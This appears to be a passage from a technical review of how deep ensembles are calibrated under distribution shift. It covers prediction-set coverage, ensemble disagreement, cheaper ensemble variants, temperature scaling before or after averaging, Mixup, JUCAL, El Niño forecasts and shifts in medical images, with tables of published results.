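The ECE concerns only the class that a model ranks first. A doctor considering several diagnoses may care more about whether the right one is on the list. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, tested how often such lists include the true class, using the image predictions from Ovadia and colleagues. For each image, they added classes from most to least probable until the total reached at least 95%. If a model gives "stop" 80%, "give way" 12% and "no entry" 5%, the set contains all three. A model with correct probabilities would produce sets that contain the true class at least 95% of the time. The table shows how often the sets contained the true class, called their coverage, and their average size.

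| | Interval coverage, undistorted | Classes in set | Interval coverage, distorted | Classes in set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, single network | 96.4% | 1.3 | 82.3% | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 98.5% | 1.6 | 89.9% | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 99.2% | 1.5 | 91.1% | 2.4 |
| ImageNet, single network | 95.3% | 11 | 85.3% | 81 |
| ImageNet, temperature scaling | 96.1% | 15 | 88.3% | 105 |
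| ImageNet, ensemble | 97.0% | 13 | 92.3% | 105 |

All the sets grew under distortion, but not enough to keep interval coverage at 95%. The ensemble came closest. Set size alone doesn't explain this, because on ImageNet its sets had the same average size as those from temperature scaling but contained the right class more often. The distorted columns average over all five strengths, so they don't show at which strengths the sets fail. On CIFAR-10, at least half of the ensemble's results still reached 95% coverage at the third strength, but coverage was lower at the fourth and fifth.

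Rotating the digits had a much larger effect. The ensemble's sets contained the right digit 99.8% of the time on ordinary images but only 52% of the time on average over the rotations. Variational inference's sets contained it 71% of the time over the rotations, but they were larger, listing 4.9 of the ten digits on average, compared with 2.1 for the ensemble.

Kompa and colleagues also tested nine regression tasks without any shift, such as predicting house prices. For each task, they trained 40 networks and took the range of the middle 95% of their predictions as the interval. On average, these intervals contained the true value only about 63% of the time, ranging from 39% for wine quality to 92% for the resistance of yacht hulls. The intervals left out the variance that each member predicts, which the standard recipe for regression would add, so the result is not evidence against deep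 ensembles in general. But it shows that the spread of the members' predictions alone can be much too narrow, even on familiar data.

### Disagreement as a warning

People who monitor a deployed model often have plenty of inputs but no labels. Jiang and colleagues (2022) proposed estimating the model's error rate from how often separately trained networks disagree. They proved that the disagreement rate equals the error rate, on average, if the ensemble is calibrated in a suitable sense. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this is circular, because checking calibration on new data requires labels, and with labels one could count the errors directly.

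One could avoid this circularity if calibration stayed the same across datasets. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. They started with the images on which the networks disagreed least and gradually added those with more disagreement. Calibration worsened steadily on both datasets as they did so, and was worse overall on CINIC-10. The error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement, so disagreement can still help to decide which images a person should check first. Using disagreement to estimate the error rate is riskier, because the ensemble's probabilities are least reliable where disagreement is high.

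Their measure of disagreement, $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$ for the averaged probabilities, also includes each member's own uncertainty, so it can be high when the members are all unsure about a blurry image but agree with one another. Abe and colleagues separated the two parts using the fact that an ensemble's uncertainty equals the members' average uncertainty plus the variance among their predictions. They then asked whether this variance is higher on shifted images than on familiar ones when the members' own uncertainty is the same.

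In an invented example, images are either easy, with a variance of 0.02 between ensemble members, or hard, with a variance of 0.10, and these values are the same in clear weather and in fog. If 20% of clear images and 60% of foggy images are hard, the average variance is 0.036 in clear weather and 0.068 in fog. It nearly doubles because more of the foggy images are hard, so the increase doesn't show that the ensemble can detect fog as something new. Each network on its own would also be less certain about the hard images, and among images with the same single-network uncertainty, fog doesn't increase the variance between members.

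Real ensembles behaved much like this. Abe and colleagues trained ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, with five copies of each, and tested them on several kinds of shifted images. Ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images overall, but among images with the same single-model uncertainty, disagreement on shifted and unshifted images differed in most comparisons by at most a few per cent, or by too little to distinguish from chance. Some artificial distortions produced exceptions, such as the strongest noise for one design, but these followed no consistent pattern across designs and datasets.

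This isn't true of every way of estimating uncertainty. Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, to 25 points between 0 and 5. Between −5 and 0, where it had no data, it was much more uncertain about the underlying curve than where it had data, even at equal levels of noise. Deep ensembles showed no such increase. If each network stays confident on a foggy image, we should expect the networks to disagree, on average, about as little as they do on an easy, clear image.

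### One large network instead of several

If disagreement carries so little extra information, a single better network might perform as well as an ensemble. Abe and colleagues tested this by comparing an ensemble of four networks with a single, wider network that had the same Brier score, 0.084, on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs that other researchers had collected in the same way as the original, both scored 0.210. The two also tended to improve on the same images. Their gains over one small network had a correlation of 0.81 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on the new ones, about as high as one would expect between two ensembles of similar quality.

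To see whether this holds more widely, they used 137 existing CIFAR-10 models, 78 existing ImageNet models and the networks they had trained themselves. Among single models, performance on ordinary images predicts performance on shifted images quite well. The ensembles followed the same trend, including those that combined four different designs, whereas a method with a particular advantage under shift should do better than the trend. The ensembles were usually better than their members on both kinds of images, but a single model with the same score on ordinary images did about as well on shifted ones.

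The evidence is weaker for calibration than for accuracy. A straight line relating models' results on ImageNet to their results on a newly collected counterpart explained 99.5% of the variation in error rates but only 11% of the variation in calibration error, because different designs fell into two separate groups. Abe and colleagues found hardly any relation between single models' ECE on ordinary images and on shifted ones, so they based their comparison on a related measure that gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. On CIFAR-10.1, however, the ensembles had a somewhat better ECE than the single models' results would suggest.

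Ovadia and colleagues had seemed to find the opposite. To test whether their ensemble did well simply because it had more parameters, they doubled the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 network. Under medium and strong distortion, the wider network was neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the narrow one.

Abe and colleagues chose a large network that already matched the ensemble on ordinary images, while Ovadia and colleagues only made theirs bigger. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the weights in most layers, which is still far fewer than ten networks have. If the wider network did worse than the ensemble on ordinary images, the trend suggests it would also do worse on distorted ones. The result from Ovadia and colleagues is therefore evidence against the claim that any larger network can match an ensemble, but Abe and colleagues don't claim this. They concede that training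 a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward.

The shifts also differed in size. The matched pair lost about 8 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, from 94% to 86%, whereas networks lose nearly 40 points under the strongest distortions. In the experiments of Ovadia and colleagues, the ensemble's advantage appeared mainly under those strongest distortions. Abe and colleagues did test four types of distortion on ImageNet, at up to the greatest strength. In those tests, single models strayed from the trend, but their results still overlapped heavily with those of the ensembles. A direct test would match a large network to an ensemble on ordinary images and compare their ECE at each strength of all 16 distortions.

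A developer can use ordinary images to find a large network with the same accuracy and Brier score as an ensemble, but not to find one whose ECE will stay low in fog, because ECE on ordinary images is a poor predictor of ECE in fog. An ensemble requires no such search and has at least a good record under strong distortion of photographs. This is a practical reason to prefer it, and it is compatible with the view of Abe and colleagues that an ensemble has no special ability to recognise new conditions.

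Some later work is consistent with their results. The theory by Dern and colleagues, in which disagreement measures how much a prediction would change in a larger model, would explain why the ensemble and the wide network improved on the same images. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (Şuteu and Şerban, 2026) cites a 2024 follow-up led by Abe, which found that forcing the members' outputs to differ makes ensembles of large networks worse.

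### Cheaper substitutes

Ten networks need ten times the computation and storage of one, so researchers have looked for ways to get several members out of one network. In *BatchEnsemble*, the members share a matrix of weights $W$ in each layer. Member $i$ has two short lists of numbers of its own, $r_i$ and $s_i$, and multiplies each entry of the shared matrix by the matching pair:

$$(W_i)_{ab} = W_{ab}\,(r_i)_a\,(s_i)_b.$$

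A member can thus strengthen or weaken whole rows and columns of $W$, but it can't change single weights independently. In the experiments by Zamyatin and colleagues, four members had 11.22 million parameters in total, compared with 11.17 million for a single network and 44.71 million for a deep ensemble of four.

BatchEnsemble achieved this saving but lost most of the benefits of a deep ensemble. Under the strongest distortion of CIFAR-10, its ECE was 0.308, compared with 0.323 for the single network and 0.206 for the deep ensemble. Dropout, with four predictions per image and no extra parameters, reached 0.251. On a measure of disagreement that is zero when all members give the same probabilities, BatchEnsemble scored 0.008 and the deep ensemble 0.176. Zamyatin and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits and found that the BatchEnsemble members had almost identical weights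 and almost never predicted different digits. BatchEnsemble also saved little training time in their set-up, where every member processed all the data. It took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble and 15 for one network.

BatchEnsemble's inventors reported better results than Zamyatin and colleagues, who attribute the difference mostly to the inventors' wider networks and much longer training. Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that much of the original gain came from the larger networks themselves, but they haven't repeated the experiment at that size.

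Şuteu and Şerban try to give the members of a shared network more room to differ. Each member gets its own copy of the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network, and with them a set of scale factors between 0 and 1. These factors determine how heavily the member relies on each internal feature. During training, an extra term in the loss pushes the members to rely on different features, and one adjustable number sets how far this goes. At one extreme, each feature belongs to a single member, and at the other, all members may share all features. On CIFAR-100 the best results lay in between. (They call the adjustable number a temperature, but it has nothing to do with temperature scaling.)

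They report that the method matches or outperforms deep ensembles with a fraction of the parameters and stays calibrated when images are distorted, though it is weaker at detecting inputs of an entirely different kind. If independent tests confirm this, the method would remove the need for much of the computing resources an ensemble uses. As with prior functions, someone would still have to choose how much the members should differ without having seen the condition missing from the training data.

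### What distorted photographs leave out

Distortion experiments show that good calibration on familiar data does not guarantee good calibration elsewhere. A deep ensemble had an expected calibration error below one point on ordinary images but about 21 points on distorted copies of the same images. These experiments are less suited to estimating how miscalibrated an ensemble will be in a particular condition missing from the training data.

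The averages depend on which distortions the researchers chose. Each of the 80 distorted test sets counts equally, but a camera in a foggy valley may encounter only one of these conditions. Some distortions also resemble the training data more than they appear to. When Ovadia and colleagues shifted CIFAR-10 photographs sideways, the ensemble's 95% prediction sets still contained the right class 98% of the time, according to Kompa and colleagues, compared with only 54% for shifted digits. One likely reason is that the CIFAR-10 networks had trained on randomly cropped photographs, in which objects could appear away from the centre.

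Distorting a whole test set also leaves the mix of classes unchanged. Artificial fog covers every sign alike, so it can't reproduce the difference between worlds A and B. In real use, fog may coincide with a different road, season or time of day, and the right probabilities change with all of them.

Distorted photographs also still belong to classes the networks were trained on. The newsgroup posts about new topics tested the networks on unfamiliar classes, and Ovadia and colleagues ran a harder test of this kind with DNA. They trained classifiers on sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them with sequences from 60 other classes mixed in. The ensemble again did best of all the methods, but fewer than 65% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were right.

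## Experiments on recalibrating an ensemble

In the distortion experiments, temperature scaling did little to improve calibration on images unlike those in the calibration set. Most experiments on recalibrating an ensemble test an easier case, in which the training, calibration and test data all come from the same distribution. Even then an ensemble often needs recalibration, because averaging tends to leave it underconfident. Recalibration must then raise its confidence, whereas an ensemble that is overconfident under conditions missing from the training data needs its confidence lowered.

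### When averaging helps calibration and when it harms it

Wu and Gales trained ten copies of each of four network designs on 45,000 CIFAR-100 images, set aside 5,000 for calibration and tested on 10,000 more. The table gives the ECE in percentage points.

| Design | Accuracy, one network | Accuracy, ensemble | ECE, one network | ECE, ensemble | ECE, ensemble with one temperature | ECE, ensemble with six temperatures |
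|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 42.1% | 49.2% | 2.9 | 11.6 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| DenseNet-100 | 76.0% | 81.3% | 11.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.9% | 82.7% | 9.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Wide ResNet | 80.1% | 83.5% | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

A single LeNet, a small design from the 1990s, was nearly calibrated. Averaging ten of them raised accuracy by 7 points but could not raise confidence, so the ensemble became underconfident and its ECE quadrupled. The two DenseNets started out overconfident, and averaging removed most of their calibration error, cutting the ECE of one by more than three quarters. Whether averaging helped depended on how overconfident the members were.

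Temperature scaling after averaging brought the ECE of all four ensembles to about 2 points or less. The last column shows a variant that sorts predictions into six confidence ranges and fits a temperature for each. It lowered the ECE of two of the ensembles slightly further.

Wu and Gales chose the temperatures that minimised the ECE instead of the more usual cross-entropy, which is a proper scoring rule. For the DenseNet-100 ensemble, a single temperature lowered the ECE but slightly worsened the cross-entropy on the test images, from 0.670 to 0.685.

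### Average first, then calibrate

Developers can calibrate the members before averaging them or calibrate the average. Rahaman and Thiery, in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, compared four procedures:

- average the members and leave the result alone;
- fit a temperature for each member separately, then average;
- apply one shared temperature to all members before averaging, and choose it so that the average is calibrated;
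- average first, then fit a temperature for the average.

The experiments focused mainly on scarce data. For CIFAR-10 they used only 1,000 labelled images, 50 of them for calibration, and for CIFAR-100 they used 5,000, with 300 held out. They also covered two other photograph collections and retinal images from diabetic patients. Each ensemble had 30 networks, and the recalibration was repeated with 50 different calibration sets.

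Plain averaging improved the Brier score considerably but made the ECE much worse. The last two procedures kept the better Brier score and performed about equally well. Calibrating after averaging could halve the ECE of a standard ensemble. Calibrating each member separately was less effective. Replacing the average with a median, or dropping outlying members, did not consistently help.

The effect also occurs with larger training sets. The next table gives their results for the full CIFAR-100 training set, with the ECE again in percentage points.

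| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8 | 0.411 |
| Ensemble of these | 78.4% | 5.9 | 0.308 |
| Single networks, each calibrated | 70.8% | 2.1 | 0.396 |
| Ensemble of calibrated networks | 78.4% | 13.2 | 0.331 |
| Ensemble calibrated after averaging | 78.4% | 3.4 | 0.303 |

Calibrating the members before combining them more than doubled the ensemble's ECE, from 5.9 to 13.2. The ensemble was more accurate than its calibrated members, which accounted for about 7.6 points of underconfidence. If the whole ECE was underconfidence, the other 5.6 points came from the ensemble being less confident where its members preferred different classes. When the members were not calibrated first, their overconfidence offset much of this underconfidence.

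The third procedure works because it leaves the members slightly overconfident by design. Wu and Gales also got good results by applying temperatures before averaging, apparently because they chose the temperatures to calibrate the ensemble rather than its members. The step at which one applies the temperature seems to matter little, as long as one fits the temperature to the ensemble's predictions.

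Later work supports this on other kinds of data. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, tested ensembles of four or eight networks on photographs, graphs, tables of forest data and news articles. On photographs, calibrating each member separately improved the members but worsened the ensemble. Fitting one temperature to the whole ensemble improved calibration on three of the four tasks, often modestly, but could harm it on the graphs, which were by far the smallest dataset, with about 4,100 examples.

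Rahaman and Thiery tried fitting the temperature to the training set instead of held-out data, but this failed. Altering the training images before fitting did not give satisfactory results either. In all their experiments the best temperature was below 1, so recalibration always raised the ensemble's confidence.

### Unequal weights

An ensemble can also give some members more weight than others. Wu and Gales calibrated an ensemble of each of their four designs, then combined the four ensembles. With equal weights, the combination had an ECE of 12.2 points. The LeNets were right only 49% of the time and were about that confident, which lowered the combination's average confidence to 74% at most. The combination was still right 83% of the time because the three better designs usually outvoted the LeNets.

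Fitting the weights on held-out images reduced the LeNets' share to 2% and the ECE to 2.2 points. This corrected most of the miscalibration, but recalibrating the weighted combination reduced the ECE further, to 1.2 points.

*On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022) presents a statistical test of whether any weighting of the members gives calibrated probabilities. Some ensembles have no such weighting. Suppose that every member gives "30" a probability between 80% and 95% on blurred signs, but "30" is right only 60% of the time. Every weighted average then also lies between 80% and 95%, so all of them are overconfident.

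### Training methods that lower confidence

Some common training methods make networks less confident by softening the labels. *Mixup* blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion, so a mixture of 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog". *Label smoothing* moves a little probability from the true class to all the others. Both can correct a single overconfident network, but averaging the predictions of several such networks lowers confidence again. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) found that the two effects together make the ensemble markedly underconfident.

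A correction called CAMixup compares confidence with accuracy for every class on held-out images after each pass through the training data, then applies Mixup only to the classes where the network is overconfident. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, it used Mixup for cats and dogs in more than 80% of the passes and for cars and ships in fewer than 10%.

The table gives the ECE, in percentage points, of their deep ensembles of four networks. The distorted columns average over 15 types of distortion at five strengths. The last row uses *AugMix*, which trains on combinations of altered copies of each image without changing the labels.

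| | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distorted | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.8 | 9.8 | 2.1 | 13.8 |
| With Mixup | 6.2 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| With CAMixup | 1.9 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 8.6 |
| With AugMix | 0.6 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 6.7 |

On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, Mixup more than quadrupled the ensemble's ECE, but on distorted images it reduced the ECE by a third. The Mixup ensemble was underconfident on ordinary images, which partly offset the overconfidence that distortion causes. A developer who compared the two ensembles' calibration only on ordinary images would choose the one without Mixup, which was worse calibrated on distorted images.

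CAMixup only partly reversed the loss of calibration on ordinary images, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. It worked better for BatchEnsemble, which shares weights and needs fewer resources, cutting the ECE on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 6.4 to 1.2 points. Adding temperature scaling to CAMixup improved calibration further on ordinary images but not on distorted ones.

AugMix gave the lowest ECE on distorted images in both datasets. It trains the networks on altered copies of the images, which exposes them to some inputs that don't look like the originals, as simulated fog would.

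### Holding data out from members that train together

Labelled images in the calibration set are not available for training. Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested three ways of dividing the data:

- With a *shared* set, all members leave out the same examples. The whole ensemble can be tested on them, but no member learns from them.
- With *disjoint* sets, each member leaves out different examples. Every example trains all members but one, so no example is new to the whole ensemble.
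- With *overlapping* sets, neighbouring members have half of their held-out examples in common. If the first member leaves out portions A and B and the second leaves out B and C, developers can test the pair on B.

For temperature scaling, a shared held-out set with 1% to 5% of the data usually gave the best results. Smaller sets made the temperature unstable, and larger ones left too little data for training. Overlapping sets worked better than shared ones when the held-out fraction was large, especially on the graph and forest data.

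The clearest gain came from *early stopping*, which ends training when results on held-out data no longer improve. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared stopping each member at its own best point with stopping all members when the ensemble performed best. The second rule let the networks train longer. Individual members were generally worse calibrated than under the first rule, but the ensemble made fewer errors on all four tasks and was at least as well calibrated. Adding temperature scaling then gave no significant further benefit.

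Tuning the penalty on large weights had mixed effects. On three of the four tasks, the best penalty was smaller for the ensemble than for a single network. The smaller penalty lowered the ensemble's ECE on photographs from 0.9 to 0.6 points. On the forest data, it reduced errors slightly but raised the ECE from 0.1 to 0.4.

Giving each ensemble member its own held-out set is risky when members share weights, because information can pass from one member's training data to another member. In some versions of BatchEnsemble, results on the held-out images resembled those on the training images, while results on the test images were much worse. Developers who relied on such a held-out set for calibration would think the ensemble was better calibrated than it was.

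### Recalibrated forecasts of El Niño

In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes (2025) tested ensembles of 100 networks on climate model data about El Niño and La Niña, the warm and cool phases of a recurring cycle in the tropical Pacific. Each network used three months of sea temperatures, ocean heat and winds to predict which of four states the cycle would be in over the next 24 months. One ensemble was trained on simulated data for 1850 to 1949, another on data up to 2024 and a third on data up to 2098.

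In new simulations of the years 1850 to 1949, each ensemble was more accurate than its best member. For forecasts up to about three months ahead, however, its Brier score was worse than that of the best member. The members were well calibrated, so the ensemble was underconfident, as in the image experiments. Temperature scaling of the averaged probabilities effectively corrected this. (Training the networks on many forecast lengths at once explained some of the loss in score, but the miscalibration also appeared when each ensemble had a single forecast length to learn.)

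That correction concerned a familiar climate. McAfee and Barnes also tested the ensembles on simulated years up to 2098, as warming changed how much temperatures and winds varied. Forecasts got worse from the early to the middle 21st century, and the members' predictions began to differ more from about 2040. Both changes were larger for the two ensembles that hadn't been trained on the later years. But for forecasts more than about ten months ahead, the members' own uncertainty estimates fell slightly as their predictions got worse.

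Abe and colleagues found that in image classifiers, disagreement between ensemble members adds little information to a single network's uncertainty. The long-range El Niño forecasts look like an exception, because there disagreement and single-network uncertainty moved in opposite directions. But disagreement didn't measure how much worse the forecasts had become. It rose by similar amounts whatever the cycle's starting phase, while the forecasts deteriorated most when they started from La Niña.

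### Adjusting uncertainty and disagreement separately

If an ensemble's members disagree more in a new condition but are individually no less certain, a method could try to give disagreement more influence. Temperature scaling can't do this because it adjusts only the averaged probabilities, which are the same whether two members each give "30" a probability of 50% or one gives it 99% and the other 1%.

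*JUCAL*, a method from Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, uses two adjustable numbers. Let $f_m(x)$ be the raw scores of member $m$ and $\bar f(x)$ the average of these scores over all $M$ members. The method predicts

$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\bar f(x) + c_2\,\bigl(f_m(x) - \bar f(x)\bigr)}{c_1}\right),$$

where softmax is the usual step from raw scores to probabilities. The number $c_1$ is a temperature that applies to every member and mainly adjusts the members' own uncertainty. The number $c_2$ stretches or shrinks each member's distance from the average score. If $c_2$ is above 1, members that disagree a little come to disagree more, and members that agree perfectly stay as they are. One chooses the pair that minimises the cross-entropy on the calibration set, for example by trying a grid of values. The networks need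 no further training.

In an invented example, three ensemble members judge whether a sign shows 30 or 80. Each member's score is its log-odds for 30, so a score of 2 means a probability of 88%. The scores are 2.1, 2 and 1.9 for a clear sign, and 4, 2 and 0 for an unfamiliar one. The average is the same, but the members disagree much more on the unfamiliar sign. The table compares JUCAL with a single temperature that has the same effect on the clear sign.

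| Ensemble's probability for "30" | Clear sign | Unfamiliar sign |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 88% | 79% |
| One temperature after averaging, $T = 0.80$ | 92% | 84% |
| JUCAL, $c_1 = 0.8$ and $c_2 = 2$ | 92% | 67% |

If the ensemble is underconfident on clear signs and overconfident on unfamiliar ones, correcting one with a single temperature makes the other worse, but JUCAL can correct both. Heiss and colleagues show the same behaviour on artificial data, where ensemble members disagree more outside the range of the training inputs, but not enough. A large $c_2$ increases this disagreement, and a $c_1$ below 1 removes the slight underconfidence inside the range.

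Heiss and colleagues evaluated JUCAL on six text-classification tasks with ensembles of fine-tuned language models. Compared with established calibration methods, JUCAL reduced cross-entropy by up to 15% and the size of prediction sets with the same coverage by up to 20%. A five-member JUCAL ensemble could outperform temperature-scaled ensembles with up to 50 members. The researchers call this version preliminary and say they are still expanding the evaluation.

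When the data lack the deployment conditions, the difficulty is choosing $c_2$. Its value reflects how disagreement relates to error in the calibration set, where the inputs with the most disagreement may be unusual signs seen in clear weather. Using that value in fog assumes that the same amount of disagreement goes with the same amount of error there. This assumption can fail, as in the El Niño forecasts, where similar rises in disagreement went with quite different losses of accuracy.

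### Corrections that carry over by luck

A correction fitted on familiar data can still help on shifted data. Rahaman and Thiery trained an ensemble with Mixup on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested it on images with added noise. The ensemble's ECE was 15.1 points, compared with 6.6 for single networks, and calibrating the averaged predictions reduced it to 1.7. The ensemble was evidently still underconfident on the noisy images, so raising its confidence helped there too. The ensemble of Zamyatin and colleagues was overconfident by about 20 points under the strongest distortions, so raising its confidence would have made its calibration worse.

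An ensemble can also be well calibrated on average over familiar data but poorly calibrated on the more unusual examples in that data. Rahaman and Thiery measured how similar each CIFAR-10 test image was to the nearest training image. The ensembles became less certain as similarity fell, but their accuracy fell faster, so they were more overconfident on images far from the training data. This trend appeared with every amount of Mixup they tried.

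They also tested whether recalibration helps to recognise images of new classes. Calibrating after averaging widened the gap in median uncertainty between familiar and new classes by 45%, but a wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that the two groups are easier to tell apart. With two classes, a temperature below 1 stretches the scale of the probabilities but never changes which of two images looks more uncertain. With ten classes the order can change, but the gap between the medians doesn't measure how much the groups still overlap.

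JUCAL can change the order only if the members disagree. If fog blurs a 30 to look like an 80, all three members in the example might prefer the wrong answer, with scores of 2.1, 2 and 1.9. JUCAL would then raise the confidence in that answer from 88% to 92%, as it does for a clear sign. A calibration set of clear images gives no reason to choose $c_1$ or $c_2$ differently, because it contains no foggy signs on which the members agree and are wrong.

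## Tests on real changes of hospital, camera and place

When a hospital buys a new scanner, or hospitals in another country start using a model, the images, the patients and the frequency of some diseases can all change at once. Distorted photographs don't reproduce such combinations, but real changes are harder to study because someone has to label images from the new place, and researchers can't increase the shift step by step.

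### Eight tasks and 420 networks

Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 networks for eight image tasks and tested them on data similar to their training data and on data from new places, devices or populations.

| Task | Classes | Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast density in mammograms | 4 | One scanner model | Five other scanner models, and another image type from the first |
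| Disease in chest X-rays | 2 | One collection | Another collection |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 5 | Images from the United States | Images from India and France, with different cameras |
| Tumour tissue under the microscope | 2 | Three hospitals | Two hospitals with different staining |
| Animals in wildlife-camera photographs | 182 | Some locations | Other locations |
| Animal categories | 17 | Some kinds in each category | Other kinds in each category |
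| Broad categories | 30 | Some kinds in each category | Other kinds in each category |
| Everyday objects | 345 | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches |

The new mammography scanners are missing conditions in the strict sense because every training image came from one scanner model. Other tasks combine a missing condition with a changed mix of known ones. For example, the two chest X-ray collections also differ in how many patients are ill.

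Roschewitz and colleagues built an ensemble by randomly drawing three networks from those they had already trained, which covered six designs. The members of a standard deep ensemble all share one design. Differences in design were an additional source of disagreement between these networks' predictions, so an ensemble of three networks with the same design might do less well.

On shifted data, the ensembles had a lower ECE than their average member with every calibration method. The Brier score improved even more clearly, but plain averaging can never make it worse than the average member's, so the lower ECE is more informative. The paper plots the errors without tabulating them, so it gives no exact figure for the remaining calibration error.

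Roschewitz and colleagues also cite *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann et al., 2023), which compares Bayesian networks. According to their summary, ensembling improved robustness under shift more than any single Bayesian method did.

### Whether to calibrate before or after averaging

Rahaman and Thiery had advised developers to average first and calibrate afterwards. On familiar data, this order gave a lower ECE in five of the eight tasks. On shifted data, however, applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging consistently gave a lower ECE.

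Roschewitz and colleagues don't explain the reversal. A plausible explanation is that an ensemble of calibrated members is underconfident on familiar data, which offsets part of the overconfidence that the shift causes. Calibrating after averaging removes the underconfidence and therefore the offset.

The earlier ensemble of separately calibrated traffic-sign networks illustrates this. Its average confidence was 88% on clear images, with 92% accuracy, and 85% in fog, with 61% accuracy. Fitting a temperature to the ensemble on clear images raises its average confidence on them to 92%. If we treat each average as a single two-class prediction, the same temperature raises confidence in fog to about 89%.

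| | Clear images, 92% accurate | Foggy images, 61% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate members, then average | 4 points underconfident | 24 points overconfident |
| Average, then calibrate | No gap | 28 points overconfident |

Calibrating the members before averaging is about 4 points better in fog and about 4 points worse on clear images. But the size of this safety margin depends on how the members behave on clear images, not on the 28 points that fog would require. If the interpretation is right, calibrating first should also do harm when a shift leaves the ensemble underconfident. That fits Rahaman and Thiery's test on noisy photographs, where calibrating after averaging greatly reduced the error of an ensemble that was probably still underconfident.

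Training methods that lower confidence involve a similar trade-off. Roschewitz and colleagues trained some networks with both label smoothing and *entropy regularisation*, which penalises very confident predictions. Without recalibration, ensembles of these networks were better calibrated than ensembles of ordinarily trained networks on shifted data in all eight tasks, but their ECE was worse on familiar data in five. Wen and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern with Mixup on distorted photographs.

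### Adding unrelated images to the calibration set

A calibration set can also include images that belong to none of the classes. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one photograph of a texture for every ten ordinary calibration images, and gave each a label that spreads the probability evenly over all classes. A network that classifies textures confidently then has a large loss on them, so fitting the temperature lowers its confidence on all images.

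For single networks, this gave the best calibration on shifted data in every task. It worked even for medical images, which look nothing like the textures, but in several tasks it worsened calibration on familiar data. Ordinary temperature scaling with textures was at least as good as a more complex method designed for dataset shift. When every calibration method used the textures, Roschewitz and colleagues found no significant differences between the methods on shifted data.

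The textures often harmed the calibration of ensembles. They worsened it on shifted retinal images, mammograms and tissue slides, and even more on familiar data. This happened whether calibration came before or after averaging. Perhaps averaging had already lowered confidence and the textures lowered it too far, but Roschewitz and colleagues don't test this. Developers can't assume that a correction that works for one network will also work for an ensemble.

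The textures also contain no information about how often a network is right on images from a new scanner. Roschewitz and colleagues chose one texture for every ten ordinary images after comparing proportions on familiar and shifted test data. A developer could copy that proportion but could not check it without labelled images from the new scanner.

They also tried *density-aware calibration*, which adjusts the temperature for each image according to how far the network's internal features are from those of known images. This should lower confidence on unfamiliar images. The method helped substantially with mammograms, made little difference in three tasks and sometimes worsened calibration on tissue slides from new hospitals. Distance from known images is evidently not a dependable measure of how overconfident a network is.

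### Networks with broader training

*Foundation models* are networks already trained on very large and varied collections of data. When fine-tuned, they were substantially better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, and ensembles of them were the best calibrated overall. Their size doesn't explain this, because larger networks trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated than smaller ones, and a network of the same design did better when it started from a foundation model.

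For missing conditions, the gain may arise because the foundation model's training data included conditions absent from the developers' own data. Large image collections probably contain many sketches and paintings, for example, so the drawings in the everyday-objects task may have been unfamiliar only to networks trained from scratch. The foundation model would then have information about drawings that an ensemble of networks trained on the same photographs lacks. Roschewitz and colleagues did not test how much of the gain comes from the foundation model's earlier exposure to the missing conditions.

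### Combining a standard model with a robust one

Networks trained in the same way on the same data are likely to rely on the same patterns. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) average the predictions of two models that rely on different patterns. The *standard* model uses any pattern that predicts the training labels, including *spurious* patterns that may not hold elsewhere. The *robust* model is trained to rely less on spurious patterns.

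In the task with 17 animal categories, the training photographs of bears show black bears and sloth bears, while the shifted ones show brown bears and polar bears. A standard model may have learned to recognise the shaggy mane of a sloth bear, which doesn't help it recognise a polar bear. A robust model would ideally rely on features that all bears share.

Kumar and colleagues calibrate each of two models on familiar data until its average confidence equals its accuracy, then average their probabilities. The table gives the average accuracy over 11 datasets with natural shifts.

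| | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust model | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Average of the calibrated models | 90.3% | 74.5% |

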